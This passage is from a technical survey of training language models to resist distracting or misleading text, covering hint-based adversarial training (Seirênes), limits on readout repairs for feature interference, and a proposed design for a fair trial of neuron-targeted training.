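Rewriting improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Yeh and colleagues give a single figure for each method and don't report how much it varies between training runs. They also tested only standard problems, which measure ability, so it is unknown whether the student became harder to mislead.

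The researchers' main example shows how easily a rewrite can change the right answer. The original problem asks how many unbroken stretches of a list contain exactly $k$ different numbers. The rewrite turns the list into a graph, with neighbouring elements connected, and asks how many connected parts contain exactly $k$ different nodes. For the list [1, 1] and $k = 1$, the original answer is 3, counting each 1 by itself and the two together. The graph has only two parts with one node, and treating equal numbers as the same node doesn't give 3 either. The researchers used another AI model to check that rewrites were equivalent, but a student model that solved this one as stated would still fail the original tests and lose its reward.

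*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the question unchanged and adding a misleading hint. The same model writes the hints and learns to resist them. The reward for a hint is the share of attempts the model gets right without it, minus the share it gets right with it. If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. If the model succeeds in only one of eight attempts without the hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. The rewards therefore favour hints that make the model fail questions it can normally answer.

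The researchers compared their method with DAPO, an established form of reinforcement learning, using the same training budget. The scores are averages across seven sets of unmodified mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | *Seirênes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

The method improves substantially on ordinary training in tests where the model sees no hints. It needs 24 full answers per training question instead of the usual eight, but it also outperformed the other methods on one competition, AIME 2025, when the researchers gave every method 40 hours on the same hardware. Hints that adapted to the model worked better than a fixed set, even when Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the fixed ones. A fixed set of neuron-targeted questions would probably become less effective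 too, since training changes the neurons they target.

For Qwen3-4B, *Seirênes* also includes tests with distracting text that the model hadn't trained on. Training almost halved the accuracy lost to distractions on MMLU, a set of academic questions, from 9.4 to 4.9. On elementary science questions, the loss fell from 19.0 to 16.2. But on GSMIR, which adds irrelevant sentences to school word problems, the loss went from 3.0 to 3.1. GSMIR is the most similar of these to a neuron-targeted test, though a loss of only 3.0 before training left little room for improvement.

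The distraction results don't include the models trained with DAPO. Ordinary training might have produced some of the same robustness by making the model better at answering the questions.

The hints also differ in content from the interfering text in a neuron-targeted test. They are typically half-true mathematics about the question itself, whereas the interfering text is unrelated to the question, such as a sentence about passwords alongside a question about the Gospels. Hints from the trained 4B model also lowered the accuracy of GPT and Gemini models by about four or five points. Because the hints mislead such different models, their effect probably doesn't depend on one particular neuron.

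Another way to use failures is to give them more weight in training. *SALMAN* (2025) ranks training examples by how stable a language model's behaviour is around them, then emphasises the least stable ones during fine-tuning. The resulting model scored higher on robustness than a conventionally fine-tuned one. Neuron-targeted testing could supply a different ranking, based on how much a shared neuron harms the model's performance on each example, but someone would have to compare the two rankings.

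### Faults that a new readout can't repair

Correctly diagnosing interference between features may not lead to a fix. In *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) study a score that should depend on one feature but is also affected by irrelevant ones. They ask whether changing the readout, the direction along which the network measures the feature, can remove the interference without changing the representation.

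Suppose "subtraction" has the direction $w = (1, 0)$ and "sailing" has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A readout along $w$ gives 1 for subtraction, but it also gives 0.6 for sailing. This interference comes from the readout, and recalibrating the readout to $(1, -0.75)$ removes it. Subtraction still gives 1, and sailing now gives $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

If we now add "chess" with the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$, any readout that registers subtraction at full strength still has the form $(1, t)$. It registers sailing at $0.6 + 0.8t$ and chess at $0.6 - 0.8t$. These add up to 1.2, so they can't both be zero. The features overlap in the representation, and no readout of this kind can separate subtraction from both sailing and chess.

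In a third case, an exact fix exists but is useless. If sailing has the direction $(0.9998, 0.02)$, almost the same as subtraction, the readout $(1, -49.99)$ cancels it but also multiplies any noise in the second coordinate by about 50.

Ahnouch and Elaachak measure the interference that no readout can avoid as

$$\chi = \min_{r \cdot w = 1} \sqrt{\sum_j (r \cdot b_j)^2}$$

where $r$ is the readout and each $b_j$ is the direction of an irrelevant feature. In the example with chess, $\chi$ is about 0.85. In the other two it is zero, so a tester also has to check the length of the readout, which shows how much it amplifies noise.

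Each case used artificial data with the same initial interference. The table shows how far the score moved when only irrelevant features changed, before and after the best practical repair. It also shows the exact fix's accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50%.

| Case | Movement before | Movement after | Accuracy with exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the readout | 0.518 | 0.150 | 99.99% |
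| Exact fix too unstable | 0.518 | 0.453 | 52.16% |
| Collision in the representation | 0.518 | 0.519 | No exact fix exists |

Most of their tests are synthetic, like this one. The exception used a multilingual sentence encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers. It measured a score that should stay the same when a sentence is translated. The exact fix made the score less stable on new sentences. A more cautious fix made the score change 7% less in the languages used to design the fix and 13% less in three others. This test covered only one layer of one small model, but it suggests that the unstable case can occur outside synthetic tests.

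Training can do more than these repairs because it can change the representation as well as the readout. For example, it could move the feature for sailing or chess to a new direction. But this would also affect everything else that uses that feature, which might be one source of the side effects Freeman and colleagues saw.

Ahnouch and Elaachak's results also limit what we can conclude from a general fall in superposition, such as the one adversarial training produced in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. Ahnouch and Elaachak trained 24 toy networks, each with 80 features in 20 dimensions. The amount of superposition explained 82% of the variation in how much an attack hurt the network when all the features were equally important, but only 11% when the analysis also included networks whose features differed in importance. In the networks with unequal importance, the most important feature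 typically suffered about a quarter as much interference as the median feature. Features in a language model are very unlikely to be equally important, so a tester has to measure the model's answers directly.

### A fair training trial

A fair trial would start with four copies of one model and train each on the same base questions, presented differently.

| Copy | Training questions | What the copy controls for |
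|---|---|---|
| Plain | No added text | Extra practice |
| Control | Matched controls | Learning to ignore an added sentence |
| Ordinary adversarial | Distractions that fooled the model, chosen without looking at neurons | Practice on failures in general |
| Neuron-targeted | Interfering text | – |

To make the training equal, researchers should train each copy until all have had the same number of questions that drew a mixture of right and wrong answers. The reinforcement-learning methods in *AR²* and *Seirênes* compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones, so there is nothing to reinforce when all the answers are right. This would happen more often with plain questions than with neuron-targeted ones, so a copy trained on plain questions would learn less from the same number of questions. Researchers should also report the total computing time, including the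 time spent finding the neurons.

Before training, the researchers should set aside some neurons for the final test. They should keep neurons that push toward the same word on the same side of the split, because training on one might repair the others. They should also split the interfering topics. If passwords appeared in both training and testing, a model could do better just by learning to ignore passwords.

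The final test would measure accuracy on questions aimed at the reserved neurons, on other attacks such as changed wording or misleading hints, and on unmodified questions. It should also include a few unrelated tasks, such as copying text. Suppose these are the percentage points lost to interfering text, compared with matched controls, on the reserved neurons:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10 |
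| Plain copy | 9 |
| Control copy | 6 |
| Ordinary adversarial copy | 5 |
| Neuron-targeted copy | 4 |

Neuron-targeted training produces a fall from 10 to 4, but ordinary adversarial training achieves five of those six points. Choosing items by neuron therefore adds only one point, which might not justify the work of finding the neurons.

A one-point difference is also hard to establish. With 2,000 questions, it is a net gain of 20 correct answers, which could be luck if the two copies disagree on 100 or more questions. The researchers would need more questions. They would also need to train each copy several times, because two runs of the same method can easily differ by a point.

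### Moving the interference elsewhere

A model can pass the original questions without becoming more robust. Suppose that in questions about passwords, the John neuron raises John's score by 1.2 relative to Luke's. Training could repair the model by stopping the neuron from firing on passwords. It could instead teach a second neuron to lower John's score by 1.2 whenever a question mentions passwords. The model would then correctly answer Luke to the question about Zacchaeus. But if the password were the name of the only Gospel that describes the wedding at Cana, the right answer would be John, and the second neuron would make the model less likely to give it. A test should therefore include questions where the old wrong answer is correct.

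Training could also move the overlap to another subject, so that passwords no longer disturb questions about the Gospels but start to disturb questions about chemistry. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that exchanging the directions of features can completely change which features interfere with a chosen one while leaving every overall measure of overlap unchanged.

If a network keeps all its features in the same space, some interference between them has to remain. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that even when each feature has its own best linear readout at full strength, the squares of the unwanted readings average at least the square of the Welch bound. A network well above that minimum can reduce its total interference, but one close to it can only move the interference around or drop features. Moving it may still be worthwhile if the interference ends up between topics that rarely occur together,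 or where a negative bias can remove it.

To find out whether the interference has moved, the researchers would have to repeat the whole neuron search on each trained copy, with the same effort as before training. If that search finds just as many new failures, the training has fixed the model's answers to the original questions but not the underlying weakness. The two-by-two check, in which the tester holds a neuron at its usual value, can then show whether the new failures depend on shared neurons. The researchers should also ask plain questions about the interfering topics to check that the model hasn't forgotten them.
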